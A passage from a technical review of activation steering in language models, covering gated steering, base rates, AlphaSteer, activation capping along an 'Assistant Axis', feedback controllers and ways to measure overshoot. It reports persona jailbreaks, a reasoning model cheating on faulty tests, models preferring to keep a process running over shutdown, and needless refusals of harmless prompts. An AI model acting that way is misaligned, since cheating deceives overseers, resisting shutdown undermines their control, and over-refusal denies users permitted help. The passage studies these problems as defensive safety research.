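These models already avoided toxicity more than 93% of the time, so this is one of the few measured gains near the top of a scale. Gemma's toxicity fell from 3.52% with DSAS to 0.48% with GAPS, but its perplexity rose from 15.76 to 16.54, so some of the improvement may come from accepting more damage within the limit. The result with m_d alone is cleaner evidence, because checking the current value lowered both toxicity, to 1.26%, and perplexity, to 15.29.

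### Learning where a prompt would push

Heyman and Vandeputte (2026), in *Steer Like the LLM*, trained a gate to imitate a prompt. They ran the same answer through a model with and without an instruction to show some trait, then subtracted the activations. The difference is the push that the instruction gives at each token. For sycophancy in Llama 3.2 3B, it was strong at some tokens and close to zero at others, quite unlike a constant steering vector. Their replacement for the prompt is

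h → h + α · max(0, w · h + b) · z

They trained the direction z and the gate's weights w and b together, so that the steered activations match the prompted ones. To compare this with a constant push trained in the same way, they adjusted the strength until both produced text with a coherence score of 80. The scores below average three traits (evil, sycophancy and hallucination) on a scale up to 100:

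| Trait score | One layer, constant | One layer, gated | Every layer, constant | Every layer, gated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B | 79.3 | 91.1 | 98.9 | 98.6 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 89.0 | 98.8 | 98.9 | 99.2 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 71.6 | 83.3 | 96.1 | 96.8 |

The gate helped a lot when the method steered one layer and made almost no difference when it steered them all. Heyman and Vandeputte suggest that later layers redistribute a constant push to the places where it belongs. The method did worse than prompting on several tests of formatting instructions. With Gemma 2 9B, the best version followed 71.9% of the instructions, compared with 85.7% for a prompt, apparently because a push along one direction cannot reproduce everything some instructions do.

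If a model already shows a trait, an instruction to show it may change the activations very little, and a gate trained to copy the instruction should then push very little. Classifier-free guidance gives similar protection when a prompt makes no difference. But in most of their experiments, Heyman and Vandeputte penalized the gate during training whenever its outputs over a whole answer summed to less than 1. The penalty prevents the gate from getting stuck at zero, but it also discourages the gate from staying at zero when no push is needed. They dropped the penalty in one benchmark because it hurt performance. A developer who wants to avoid redundant pushes would have another reason to drop it.

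### When harmful requests are rare

Most of the prompts a gate steers can be harmless even if its error rate is low. Suppose 1% of 10,000 prompts are harmful, and a gate catches 90% of the harmful prompts and wrongly flags 5% of the harmless ones. It steers 90 of the 100 harmful prompts and 495 of the 9,900 harmless ones, so about 85% of the 585 steered prompts are harmless.

Catching more harmful prompts barely changes the share of steered prompts that are harmless, which is still 83% at a detection rate of 99%. Cutting false alarms from 5% to 1% instead lowers it to 52%. The problem is easy to miss in testing because test sets usually contain about as many harmful prompts as harmless ones. In an even mixture, only 5% of the prompts the original gate steers would be harmless.

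CAST's results suggest error rates in this range. With Zephyr, constant steering increased refusals of both harmless and harmful prompts. CAST's increase was about 7% as large for harmless prompts and 83% as large for harmful ones. If CAST steered those shares of harmless and harmful prompts in a service where 1% of requests are harmful, 89% of the steered prompts would be harmless. The same estimate for Hermes 2 Pro is 65%.

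Most of the correctly flagged prompts do not need steering either. If the model already refuses 95% of harmful prompts, and the rate is the same for those the gate flags and those it misses, it would have refused about 85 of the 90 without steering. Steering could therefore prevent a harmful answer on fewer than 5 of the 585 flagged prompts. Steering only when the model is not already refusing would avoid the redundant interventions on harmful prompts, but it would remove few of the false alarms, because the model is rightly answering nearly all of those requests.

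The gate is still far better than no gate. In the earlier example, a push raised refusals from 95% to 98.1% on harmful prompts and from 5% to 12.5% on harmless ones. Applied to the 10,000 requests, it has these effects:

| | Steer every prompt | Steer flagged prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful prompts steered | 100 | 90 |
| Harmless prompts steered | 9,900 | 495 |
| Additional correct refusals | 3.1 | 2.8 |
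| Additional needless refusals | about 740 | about 37 |

Steering causes about 240 needless refusals for each additional correct one without the gate, and 13 with it. The true number with the gate is probably higher, because the harmless prompts that the gate flags tend to resemble harmful ones, and steering may more easily make the model refuse those.

GAPS makes a similar assumption about base rates at each coordinate, since m_d treats toxic and non-toxic text as equally likely. Fereidouni and colleagues point out that a developer who expects mostly benign text could change this. In the example with averages of 2 and 0, assuming that 1% of text is toxic moves the boundary from 1 to 3.3. That nearly eliminates false alarms but leaves about 90% of toxic values unsteered, because a single coordinate is too weak a signal to identify something rare.

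### Making unneeded pushes harmless

Two other approaches accept that a gate will make mistakes. Sheng, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *AlphaSteer*, design the push so that it vanishes on benign prompts without any threshold. They replace the fixed vector with one computed from the activation:

h → h + αMPh

The matrix P removes the part of an activation h that lies in the span of a sample of benign activations. If h is benign, Ph should be close to zero, and so should the push, MPh. Regularized least squares then fits M so that MPh is as close as possible to the refusal vector r when h comes from a malicious prompt. This problem has an exact formula for its solution, so M needs no iterative training.

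Suppose activations have two coordinates, all benign examples have the form (x, 0), and a typical malicious one is (1, 1). P then keeps only the second coordinate, and M maps a value of 1 there to r. A benign activation of (3, 0) gets no push, the malicious one gets r, and an unusual but harmless prompt at (1, 0.2) gets a fifth of r. AlphaSteer therefore varies the size of the push instead of switching it on or off, and how well it protects harmless prompts depends on how well the benign sample covers what users will ask. It also gives the full push to a malicious prompt that the model is already refusing.

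Sheng and colleagues report that AlphaSteer resisted jailbreaks better than earlier steering methods while largely preserving general ability. In the toxicity comparison by Ferrando de las Morenas and colleagues, one model produced fewer toxic continuations with AlphaSteer than with a constant vector (11.4% against 13.7%), but the other two produced more (6.9% against 4.5%, and 16.3% against 14.2%). That comparison used only a few dozen training sentences, which is very little data for estimating a whole matrix.

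In *Steering Without Side Effects*, Stickland, Lyzhov and colleagues (2024) change the model instead of the steering. They considered steering only suspicious prompts, but expected the classifier to make mistakes. They tried simple classifiers on the activations at several of Llama 2 7B Chat's 32 layers. Layer 20 was the lowest at which a classifier recognized ordinary test questions as safe significantly more often than chance, with an accuracy above 60%. Using a separate safety model as the classifier would have roughly doubled the memory required.

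The *KL-then-steer* method first trains the model on benign requests while random steering vectors push its activations. The training minimizes the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far the steered model's next-token probabilities are from those of the original, unsteered model. The model thus learns to answer benign requests normally even when steered. Developers then steer it as usual.

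In principle, this training could teach the model to ignore steering. The researchers found that steering still worked on jailbreaks, which they attribute to jailbreaks looking unlike the training requests. Their best version reduced successful jailbreaks by 44% and lowered the MT-Bench score by only 1.5%. The original model already resisted about 80% of handwritten jailbreaks, so steering strengthened a behavior the model mostly showed. If the researchers' explanation is right, the training may give the least protection to harmless requests that resemble jailbreaks.

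### The case for steering every prompt

A gate can miss the prompts that matter most, and it is one more component to build and tune. A developer might reasonably prefer mild steering that is always on.

A missed prompt usually matters little when the model has its own safety training. In the example, the gate misses 10 harmful prompts. If its mistakes are unrelated to the model's, the model still refuses 9.5 of those prompts on average, and constant steering would have added only 0.3 refusals. But a disguise that fools the model may also fool the gate. In the worst case, the five harmful prompts that the model answers are all among the ten that the gate misses, so gated steering adds no refusals.

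Zhao and colleagues' comparison on seven kinds of jailbreak shows that this can nearly happen. Jailbreak Antidote and Surgical steer every prompt. Each cell gives the share of attacks resisted, then the share of safe but dangerous-sounding requests answered:

| Method | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen 2.5 7B | Gemma 2 9B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unsteered | 38.1% / 94.4% | 41.4% / 95.0% | 30.3% / 86.3% |
| CAST | 63.4% / 95.0% | 42.0% / 95.6% | 34.1% / 82.0% |
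| Jailbreak Antidote | 76.6% / 91.5% | 69.6% / 92.2% | 41.6% / 83.4% |
| Surgical | 75.7% / 82.4% | 40.0% / 95.3% | 79.0% / 90.5% |
| AdaSteer | 91.9% / 97.9% | 91.7% / 91.1% | 85.9% / 92.8% |

CAST barely improved on the unsteered Qwen and Gemma models. The methods that always steer resisted more attacks than CAST in five of six comparisons, though they sometimes also refused needlessly more often. AdaSteer, which steers conditionally too, resisted the most attacks on every model, so CAST's failure comes from how it recognizes harm, not from conditional steering in general. But AdaSteer had an advantage because Zhao and colleagues adjusted it on a small set of jailbreaks separate from the test.

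The argument from simplicity also has some support. CAST needs a different layer, threshold and direction of comparison for each model, and the thresholds for harm ranged from 0.031 to 0.558. In Heyman and Vandeputte's results, a constant push at every layer did about as well as a gated one. More careful gates can also take a lot of compute. *Deployable Per-Instance Multi-Layer Activation Steering for Large Language Models* (2026) reports that only one kind of rule kept the full gain without ever causing the output to collapse, and it required generating text at each candidate setting and checking its perplexity.

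Comparisons that use the same vector favor gating. DSAS reduced toxicity further than constant steering on all three models at about the same cost. A gate also steers less overall, however, and a developer can do that without any classifier. *VERS* (2026) includes the control that most studies lack, which is to skip steering at random. Its researchers steered a reasoning model to cut down on redundant doubt and save tokens. Their gate was supposed to pause the steering when the doubt was productive. The gate and the random rule each left about 28% of the possible points unsteered:

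| | Gate | Random skipping |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 86.75% | 87.75% |
| Tokens saved | 20.1% | 29.5% |
| Productive episodes of doubt per answer | 0.48 | 0.24 |

The gate preserved more productive doubt, but this did not make the answers more accurate. Each time it paused the steering, a whole run of mostly redundant doubt could continue. A gate can therefore act at the right moments and still fail to improve the result. The design in *Right Token, Right Time* (2026) is suitable for testing this because its competing gates share the same vector, layer and strength per token.

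## Setting a level instead of adding a fixed push

With an on-off gate, every steered activation gets the same push, whether it falls slightly short of the desired behavior or shows none of it. A developer can instead set a target level for the behavior and base the size of each push on the gap between the activation and that target. An activation that has already reached the target then gets no push.

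### The Assistant Axis

The fullest study of this approach concerns a model's overall character. Chat models can play many characters, but they are trained to answer as a helpful assistant unless asked for something else. In *The Assistant Axis*, Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026) looked for the direction that separates this default character from the others in Gemma 2 27B, Qwen 3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B.

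They used 275 roles, including gamer, consultant, oracle and ghost. Each role had five system prompts, and the model answered the same 240 questions under each one, which gave 1,200 answers per role. They also collected 1,200 answers from each model as itself. Another language model judged how fully each answer took on its role. The researchers averaged the activations over the fully role-played answers for each role, then computed at every layer

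v = (average activation of the default Assistant) − (average over the fully played roles)

This difference is the *Assistant Axis*. A separate analysis suggests that it reflects something important in the models. The direction along which the roles differed most ran from characters such as bards and ghosts to evaluators and consultants, with the default Assistant almost at one end. In the middle layer of each model, this direction's cosine similarity with the Assistant Axis was above 0.71.

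A model's position on the axis changes during a conversation. In simulated conversations of up to 15 turns, models stayed near the Assistant end when helping with code, but drifted away from it in therapy-like conversations and philosophical ones about AI. The user's latest message explained 53% to 77% of the variation in where the next answer fell on the axis. A push that suits one message may therefore be unnecessary for the next.

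### A floor under the projection

To keep a model near its default character, Lu and colleagues introduced *activation capping*:

h → h − v · min(h · v − τ, 0)

Here v has length 1, so h · v is the projection in the activation's own units, not on the 0-to-1 scale used earlier. Despite the method's name, τ is the lowest projection the method allows. Replacing min with max makes τ the highest projection allowed.

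Suppose v = (0.6, 0.8) and the floor is 10. The activation (5, 5) has a projection of 0.6 × 5 + 0.8 × 5 = 7, which is 3 below the floor. The minimum of −3 and 0 is −3, and subtracting −3v adds 3v. The activation moves to (6.8, 7.4), whose projection is exactly 10. The activation (12, 6) has a projection of 12. The minimum of 2 and 0 is 0, so the formula leaves it alone. The table compares the floor with a fixed push of 3:

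| Projection before | With a floor of 10 | With a fixed push of 3 |
|---|---|---|
| 7 | 10 | 10 |
| 9.5 | 10 | 12.5 |
| 12 | 12 | 15 |

The push shrinks to zero as the projection approaches the floor, whereas Steer-to-Target-Projection jumps abruptly at its boundary. Unlike a floor, clamping also pulls down any value above its target.

### Where to put the floor

To choose τ, Lu and colleagues measured projections in 912,000 answers from their experiments with characters and traits. They tried floors at the 1st, 25th, 50th and 75th percentiles and different groups of neighboring layers. The 25th percentile gave the best trade-off between safety and ability. Capping helped only when they applied it to several layers at once. The best groups were layers 46 to 53 of 64 in Qwen and layers 56 to 71 of 80 in Llama.

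The researchers report that the 25th percentile is also roughly where the average Assistant answer falls, which is surprisingly low for a character that defines one end of the axis. However, *The Assistant Persona Differs Across Languages in Activation Space* (Yoo, Rozen and Harris, 2026) later found that the average of Qwen's default answers in English lies above the floor.

A floor near the Assistant's average still affects a lot of ordinary text, because the Assistant shows the behavior more strongly on some tokens than on others. If the projections of ordinary answers follow a bell curve centered on the floor, half of the tokens fall below it and get a push. Lowering the floor by one standard deviation would leave only 16% of tokens below it and cut the average push across all tokens to about a fifth of its original size.

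### What capping achieved

The main test used 1,100 jailbreaks that told the model to play a character likely to help with something harmful. Capping cut the rate of harmful answers by nearly 60%. It did not lower overall performance on four benchmarks of instruction following, general knowledge, math and emotional intelligence. Some settings slightly improved the scores. Because Lu and colleagues picked the best of many settings using these same tests, the result may be somewhat optimistic.

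Substantial harm remained. Without steering, between 65.3% and 88.5% of the jailbreaks succeeded, depending on the model, so a 60% reduction would leave 26% to 35%. When the researchers asked the same harmful questions without a jailbreak, the models gave harmful answers only 0.5% to 4.5% of the time. The jailbroken models therefore still gave harmful answers more often, even with their projection restored to a typical level, presumably because a jailbreak also changes the model in ways the axis does not capture.

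They also replayed longer conversations, keeping the user messages the same. In one, Qwen without capping encouraged a user who believed they were uncovering a new form of AI consciousness, even after the user said their family was worried. With capping, it hedged and did not reinforce the delusion.

These results do not establish that a floor works better than a fixed push. Lu and colleagues found that a fixed push toward the Assistant also reduced harmful answers, but they applied it at a single middle layer and ran the benchmarks only on capping. Their appendix compares capping along two different directions but does not compare capping to a fixed push. When Yoo and colleagues used a fixed push in the same Qwen model, against a different jailbreak in nine languages, clear help with harmful requests fell from 51.1% to 22.9%, a reduction of 55%. If a floor has an advantage, it is probably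 that it preserves more of the model's abilities. To confirm this, someone would have to compare the two methods on the same benchmarks at the same level of safety.

Lu and colleagues tested capping on only two models, Qwen and Llama. Both are open and dense (they use all their parameters for every token), and neither reasoned at length before answering. Meek, Cox and colleagues (2026) extended capping to a reasoning model, Qwen3.5-27B, in *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Realistic Scenarios Through Representation Engineering*. They gave it programming tasks with deliberately faulty tests that it could pass only by cheating, and capped the projection of its reasoning tokens along a cheating direction. This projection was especially volatile shortly before the model cheated, and a cap can remove the spikes without changing the reasoning between them. The researchers report that capping disturbed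 the activations less than adding a vector everywhere, and that cheating fell significantly without a comparable loss of coherence or ability.

### Computing the strength from a target

A floor acts only on activations below it. Stolfo, Balachandran and colleagues (2024), in *Improving Instruction-Following in Language Models through Activation Steering*, had earlier used a target that acts in both directions. They built a vector for each formatting instruction, such as writing in lowercase or producing valid JSON (a structured data format), by comparing activations on requests with and without that instruction. If u is the vector scaled to length 1 and z̄ is the average projection when the instruction is present, the method is

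h → h + cu, where c = z̄ − h · u

With a target of 10, an activation at 7 gets a push of 3, and one at 12 gets a push of −2. Setting a level this way prevents an excess, but it can also weaken a behavior that was already fine.

Stolfo and colleagues ran one of the few experiments that compare steering at low and high starting levels, testing four models with and without the written instruction. Without the instruction, steering raised the share of compliant answers from about 10% to about 30%. With it, the models already complied 60% to 90% of the time, and steering helped two of the four. Answer quality fell slightly in most models, and a few answers became repetitive or meaningless.

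The protection against redundant steering came partly from the formula and partly from how the researchers chose layers. For each instruction, they looked for a layer where steering improved results on practice prompts, and they did not steer if they found none. The formula may also set the wrong projection partway through an answer, because they measured z̄ at the last token of the prompt, just before the answer begins, but applied it at every token.

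### The same angle at different lengths

A projection depends on both the direction and the length of an activation:

h · v = ‖h‖ cos θ

where θ is the angle between the activation and the steering vector. An activation of length 20 with a cosine of 0.5 has a projection of 10. So does an activation of length 100 with a cosine of 0.1, although it points in a very different direction.

In *A Geometric Account of Activation Steering through Angle-Norm Decomposition*, Aparin and Gaintseva (2026) examined whether a behavior depends on an activation's direction or its length. They trained classifiers to recognize truthfulness, toxicity and positive sentiment in the activations of seven models. On one sentiment test with Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, the classifier was right 92.5% of the time using the whole activation, 92.4% using only the direction, and 53.4% using only the length. Results for the other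 models and datasets were similar, so these concepts depend almost entirely on direction.

Length still affects how much damage steering does. To bring an activation to a chosen cosine γ with the steering vector, one can keep adding the vector until the angle is right. If c is the cosine before steering, this takes a push of

α = ‖h‖ · (γ√(1 − c²) / √(1 − γ²) − c)

Rotating the activation can reach the same angle without changing its length. For example, if an activation of length 10 is at a right angle to the steering vector, so that c = 0, and the target cosine is 0.7, adding requires a push of 9.8. This increases the activation's length to 14 but leaves the part perpendicular to the steering vector at 10. Rotation keeps the total length at 10, with 7 along the steering vector, but shrinks the perpendicular part to 7.1. It therefore also weakens whatever the activation represents apart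 from the steered concept.

Aparin and Gaintseva tested this by rotating activations to a fixed cosine and then multiplying their length. The table gives the perplexity of steered models on ordinary text as a multiple of its unsteered value, followed by the change in the steered behavior in percentage points:

| Target cosine | Perplexity, original length | Perplexity, 1.2 × length | Behavior, original length | Behavior, 1.2 × length |
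|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.10 | 1.12 | +1.6 | +0.8 |
| 0.3 | 1.71 | 1.69 | +6.0 | +6.0 |
| 0.5 | 7.98 | 6.21 | +6.7 | +7.3 |
| 0.7 | 151.8 | 83.5 | +3.5 | +4.8 |

At a cosine of 0.7, making the activation 20% longer nearly halved the perplexity without weakening the behavior. Even so, 0.7 was clearly too high at either length, since it improved the behavior less than 0.5 did and made perplexity many times worse.

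Aparin and Gaintseva suggest that a fixed length leaves too little room for other information once the steered concept takes up much of the activation. Most transformers normalize an activation before each layer, so the next layer receives the same input at either length. But the layer then adds its output to the unnormalized activation, and the original information keeps more of its weight if that activation is longer. This could explain why a longer activation causes less damage, although they did not test the mechanism. When they added a fixed vector at every token instead, shrinking each activation back to its original length afterwards made little difference.

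These results are relevant to the method in *Minimizing Collateral Damage in Activation Steering*, which also starts from a chosen level and looks for the least disruptive change that reaches it while preserving the activation's length. At high levels, letting the length grow might do less damage.

A floor adds to the activation without shrinking anything else, so it avoids the main drawback of rotation. However, it sets a projection rather than an angle, so a short activation has to point more closely along the steering vector than a long one to reach it. The same floor can therefore be much more severe at some tokens than at others. In the six chat models that Aparin and Gaintseva tested, the standard deviation of activation length was 11% to 21% of the average for generated tokens. Across all prompt tokens, the standard deviation was at least as large as the average, partly because the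 first token often has an extreme length.

### Adjusting the strength along the way

A floor guarantees a projection but does not check what the model does with it. A *feedback controller* measures the result and adjusts the push repeatedly. Engineers often use a PID controller, named after its proportional, integral and derivative terms. If e is the gap between the target and the current measurement, then

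push = K_P · e + K_I · (sum of past gaps) + K_D · (change in e)

where the three constants set the weight of each term. A car's cruise control illustrates their roles. With only the proportional term, a car set to 100 km/h might climb a hill at 95, because it needs a gap of 5 to produce the extra power. The integral term keeps growing while the gap lasts, which brings the car up to 100 but can carry it past. The derivative term eases off when the gap is closing quickly.

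In *Activation Steering with a Feedback Controller*, Nguyen, Vu and colleagues (2025) show that common steering methods correspond to the proportional term alone. They applied all three terms from layer to layer. In Qwen2.5-3B and in an untrained 150-layer network, the proportional term left a lasting gap. Adding the integral term closed the gap but first overshot the target, and the derivative term reduced the overshoot. But they measure the gap as the difference between the average activations of two datasets and compute the vectors in advance, so a prompt that already brings out the behavior gets the same vectors as any other.

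To avoid redundant pushes, a controller has to take new measurements during generation. *Right Token, Right Time* describes a controller called CLABS that pushes harder when an answer falls short of its target. The paper proves that CLABS is stable for a certain range of settings, but the proof assumes that the model responds linearly to steering.

The clearest evidence for feedback comes from *Noise Out, Bias In* (2026), in which researchers tried to give a diffusion language model a chosen bias. This kind of model writes a whole text and refines it over many passes, so a controller can measure the answer and correct course before the text is final. The researchers compared the controller with constant strengths that had the same overall average, 3.28:

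| Strength | Size of the bias, in points | Corrupted outputs |
|---|---|---|
| The same constant for every item | 3.5 | 20.8% |
| A constant for each item, equal to the controller's average on it | 8.4 | 13.4% |
| Feedback | 16.7 | 7.8% |

The unsteered model had a bias of 1.8 points. Because the average strength is the same in every row, the controller's advantage cannot come from steering less overall. Setting the strength once from the model's unsteered state produced a bias of only 4.8 points. In this experiment, measuring the baseline level only at the start did not work as well as measuring again along the way. An ordinary language model may benefit less because it cannot revise what it has written.

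### Feedback in robots

Robots allow a more direct measurement, because a controller can read the height or speed of an arm. In *Closed-Loop Neural Activation Control in Vision-Language-Action Models*, Babu, Kotevska and colleagues (2026) steered OpenVLA, a model that turns camera images and written instructions into movements. They selected ten neurons related to motion and set their activations either to a constant or to a value that a controller updated at every step. One controller was a PID controller, and the other learned by trial and error, with rewards for steering and for completing the task.

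On a set of pick-and-place tasks, they got these results:

| Method | Height score | Success, height steering | Average speed | Success, speed steering |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unsteered | 39.2 | 40% | 16.9 cm/s | 40% |
| Constant of 20 | 48.0 | 12.5% | 25.2 cm/s | 14.9% |
| PID controller | 47.3 | 46% | 18.9 cm/s | 45.8% |
| Learned controller | 48.1 | 47.6% | 21.4 cm/s | 48.9% |

For height, both controllers had about the same effect as the strong constant, and the robot still completed its tasks. For speed, they had a smaller effect than the constant, so part of their higher success rate may come from steering less.

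On a larger benchmark, LIBERO, the results mostly show what happens when a controller hardly steers. The unsteered robot completed 71.4% of tasks. Adding a constant of 20 cut this to 27.4% when the target was height and to about 2% when it was speed, while the two controllers kept it between 71% and 76%. But the PID controller barely changed the robot's speed, which averaged 14.3 cm/s across the four task groups, compared with 14.2 without steering and a target of 30. A weak constant of 5 also kept success at about 71%. The learned controller did slightly better than the unsteered robot, but the researchers trained it separately on each task with a reward for success, so it may have learned to do the tasks better.

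The speed and height targets were also above anything the unsteered robot had reached, and the height target was twice the arm's starting height. A controller eases off as the gap to its target closes, so it never eases off if the target is out of reach.

### The smallest sufficient step

A developer can also skip the target and look for the weakest push that changes the answer. Davaripour (2026), in *Guarded Gradient-Based Activation Steering of Shutdown Responses in Qwen3.5-0.8B*, tested such a rule on multiple-choice questions about shutting down a computer process. One answer accepted the shutdown and the other kept the process running. The rule works as follows:

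1. A classifier estimates whether the question concerns a shutdown. If the probability is below 0.45, the rule does nothing.
2. If the model already prefers to accept the shutdown, the rule also does nothing.
3. Otherwise, it tries pushes equal to 1%, 2%, 5%, 10% and 20% of the activation's length, in that order.
4. It keeps the first push that changes the preferred answer to accepting the shutdown without moving much probability to tokens other than the two answers.
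5. If no push passes, it keeps the unsteered answer.

The second step prevents redundant steering, because a model that already gives the desired answer gets no push. But the rule rarely had any effect. The held-out test presented each question twice, with its answers in both orders. In 84 of these presentations, the classifier correctly detected a shutdown and the model preferred to keep running, and the rule changed the answer in 2 of them. In both cases, the model had already accepted the shutdown when the same answers appeared in the opposite order.

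The method changed no answers in 192 presentations of unrelated questions, even though the classifier wrongly flagged some of the questions. This is weaker evidence of safety than it seems, because those questions had no answer about accepting a shutdown, so the rule may have had nothing to switch to. The method also needs to know which answer is right and has to run the model up to five more times, which would be much harder for open-ended writing.

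### What a floor cannot fix

A floor helps only if its vector promotes the intended behavior. When Stolfo and colleagues built vectors from instructions to avoid a particular word, the vectors made the model more likely to use that word. A floor along such a vector would have guaranteed a minimum push toward the mistake. They solved the problem by building a vector for including the word and subtracting it. Meek and colleagues' vector for cheating had a cosine similarity of 0.35 with their vector for openly declining to cheat, perhaps because both occur when the model is about to finish its reasoning. A limit on the original cheating vector might therefore also have suppressed honest decisions to stop. They subtracted one vector from the other to remove the overlap.

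The right direction can also vary with context. Yoo and colleagues built a separate Assistant Axis for each of 31 languages in Qwen. The cosine similarity with the English axis was 0.911 for Spanish but only 0.378 for Swahili. Two independent versions of the Swahili axis had a similarity of 0.886 to each other, so measurement error explains only part of the difference. Lifting a Swahili answer by 1 along the English axis would move it only 0.378 along the Swahili axis.

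The same study shows how a level set in one language can be wrong for others. Of the 31 languages, English was the only one in which the average default answer lay above Lu and colleagues' floor. In the other 30, a floor calibrated in English would push the model even when it was behaving normally, and the push would be largest in languages with little text on the web. Some of this extra push might help, since models tend to be less safe in those languages. But Yoo and colleagues measured only where the answers lay and did not run the capping, so nobody knows whether the push would make the model safer or just less capable in those languages.

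A single floor is also appropriate only if the behavior is wanted everywhere. This is nearly true of the Assistant's character, but not of refusal. Suppose a harmful request that the model refuses has a projection of 12 along a refusal vector, and a request for career advice has a projection of 1. A floor of 10 would leave the harmful request unchanged and push the career advice by 9. A fixed push of 3 would at least move both equally. A floor on refusal therefore needs a test for harm, as does a gate that checks only for a missing refusal.

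A model sometimes has good reason to depart from even the Assistant's character. Lu and colleagues found that requests to write in a particular author's voice moved models away from the Assistant end, and a floor would resist that movement whether or not it did any harm. They also note that angels and demons are about equally far from the Assistant, although playing a demon led to more harmful answers. None of their four benchmarks tests fiction or role-play, where a floor seems most likely to spoil good answers.

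Finally, a floor cannot reduce a behavior that is already excessive. Phi-3 Mini refused some safe XSTest prompts even without steering, and a floor on refusal could only leave those refusals in place or add to them. A ceiling could reduce them, but refusals of dangerous requests can lie equally far along the vector, and any ceiling that held back one kind would then hold back the other.

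## How to detect overshoot

Fixed pushes, gates and floors all require the developer to choose a numerical setting. To find where overshoot begins, the developer has to measure both the gain and the harm at several settings. Researchers often look mainly at the gain. For example, He et al. chose strengths of about 0.3 to 0.5 because refusals of unsafe requests peaked there, but at those strengths the larger of their two models refused about half of the safe requests in XSTest.

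### A procedure

1. Choose the test prompts and measure the baseline level by running the unsteered model on them. Include prompts that call for the behavior, similar prompts that do not, and ordinary tasks.
2. Raise the strength from zero in large steps until the text visibly breaks down.
3. Test smaller steps below that point, and plot the gain in the behavior and each cost against strength.
4. Estimate how common each kind of prompt is in real use and how much each kind of error matters. Stop where the next step costs more than it gains.
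5. Test the chosen strength again on new prompts and under changed conditions.

The first step can make the later ones unnecessary. In *Beyond Multiple Choice*, Braun, Eickhoff and Bahrainian (2025) steered models away from toxicity when writing summaries. This made no measurable difference because the summaries contained almost no toxicity to begin with. The first step is also the time to decide which unrelated behaviors to test, using forecasts of side effects or a ready-made suite such as SteerScope.

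Taimeskhanov and colleagues recommend a similar search. They would first find the largest strength at which the output has not clearly degenerated, then look below it for the strength that brings out the most of the behavior while keeping the loss of quality within a limit, such as a maximum rise in cross-entropy. The limit caps the damage, but if the model already shows the behavior, a developer can reach the limit with almost no gain. Comparing the gain and damage from each increase in strength avoids this.

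Suppose a service receives 10,000 requests, of which 100 are harmful, 900 are harmless but resemble harmful ones, and 9,000 are ordinary questions. A sweep gives these invented results:

| Strength | Harmful requests refused | Similar harmless requests refused | Ordinary questions answered correctly |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 90% | 5% | 80.0% |
| 1 | 94% | 6% | 79.9% |
| 2 | 96% | 8% | 79.7% |
| 3 | 97% | 12% | 79.2% |
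| 4 | 95% | 20% | 77.0% |

The developer decides that one harmful answer is as bad as 20 needless refusals or 20 wrong answers. Each step then has the following effects on the 10,000 requests:

| Step | Harmful answers prevented | Value of the gain | Added needless refusals | Added wrong answers | Net benefit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 1 | 4 | 80 | 9 | 9 | +62 |
| 1 to 2 | 2 | 40 | 18 | 18 | +4 |
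| 2 to 3 | 1 | 20 | 36 | 45 | −61 |
| 3 to 4 | −2 | −40 | 72 | 198 | −310 |

The best of these strengths is 2, although refusals of harmful requests peak at 3. A strength of 3 is slightly better than no steering, with a total benefit of 5, so a developer who compared only those two would approve it and miss most of the benefit of 66 at a strength of 2.

The answer depends on the weights. The second step is no longer worth taking if a harmful answer counts as only 10 lesser errors, and the first step isn't either if it counts as fewer than 4.5. The baseline level also matters. A model that already refused 99.5% of harmful requests could prevent at most half a harmful answer on average, equivalent to 10 lesser errors at the original weight. If the first step still added 18 lesser errors, any strength in the table would be an overshoot.

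Real measurements are less exact than those in the example. On an exam of 1,000 questions, the difference between two independent scores near 80% has a standard error of about 1.8 points, more than twice the loss of accuracy between strengths 0 and 3. Small losses are easier to detect when you use the same questions at every strength and count the answers that change.

### What each warning sign catches and misses

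Counting how often a model refuses harmless prompts measures overshoot directly, provided the prompts resemble harmful ones. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026) compares refusal rates on harmful and harmless prompts as steering strength rises. Both rates rise, and the gap between them shows how selective the steering is. In the invented example, the gap is 85 percentage points without steering, 88 at strengths 1 and 2, and 75 at strength 4. The paper also finds that different refusal vectors behave almost identically at high strength but differ at moderate strength, so testing only at high strength is a poor way to choose between them. Refusal counts don't detect wrong answers, such as those the steered Phi-3 Mini gave.

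*Benchmark accuracy* can miss a breakdown in a model's writing. In *Steering at the Source*, Izawa, Minegishi and colleagues (2026) steered two models with 7 and 8 billion parameters toward and away from six personas, including evil, humorous and passionate. For five of the six, MMLU scores changed by no more than 0.5%, even at steering strengths that made the models' writing incoherent. Scores on IFEval, a test of following checkable instructions, fell modestly and only after the writing had begun to break down. The MMLU scores may have stayed stable because the researchers steered only the response, and a multiple-choice response can be a single letter.

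*Cross-entropy under the unsteered model* measures how unlikely the steered text looks to the original model. The developer feeds the text back in without steering and computes

−(1/T) · Σ ln p₀(xₜ | earlier text)

where T is the number of tokens and p₀ is the unsteered probability of each token xₜ. Herbster and colleagues ran this check with an honest system prompt in place, to see how natural the steered answers looked to a well-behaved model. It catches strange wording, but it can also count a wanted change as damage if the unsteered model would rarely have produced it. This is less of a problem for a behavior the model already shows, because text with that behavior was likely before steering.

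Repetitive text can have low perplexity because even an unsteered model expects another "happy" after "happy happy happy". In *Extracting and Steering Emotion Representations in Small Language Models*, Jeong (2026) increased the strength of emotion vectors tenfold. In one small Gemma 3 model, the text became repetitive and its perplexity fell from 60.5 to 19.6. In a Llama 3.2 model, the text became incoherent and perplexity rose from 14.9 to about 1,870. In a Gemma 2 model, perplexity fell from 29.8 to 5.0, but Jeong classified the text as coherent, so a fall doesn't prove damage. A large change in either direction is a reason to read the text.

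*KL divergence* compares all the next-token probabilities, not just those of the tokens the model chose:

KL = Σ p(z) · ln(p(z) / p₀(z))

Here p(z) is the steered probability of token z, p₀(z) is its unsteered probability, and the sum runs over the vocabulary. A divergence of zero means steering did not change the probabilities. If only two tokens are possible and steering raises one of them from 50% to 72%, the divergence is about 0.1. The divergence can reveal a change before it appears in the text, but it does not show whether the change is an improvement or damage.

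KL divergence also rises little when steering amplifies a behavior the model already shows. If a token starts at 95% probability, raising it to 100% gives a divergence of only 0.05. A larger value at that position means that steering has moved some probability to other tokens, which is more worrying.

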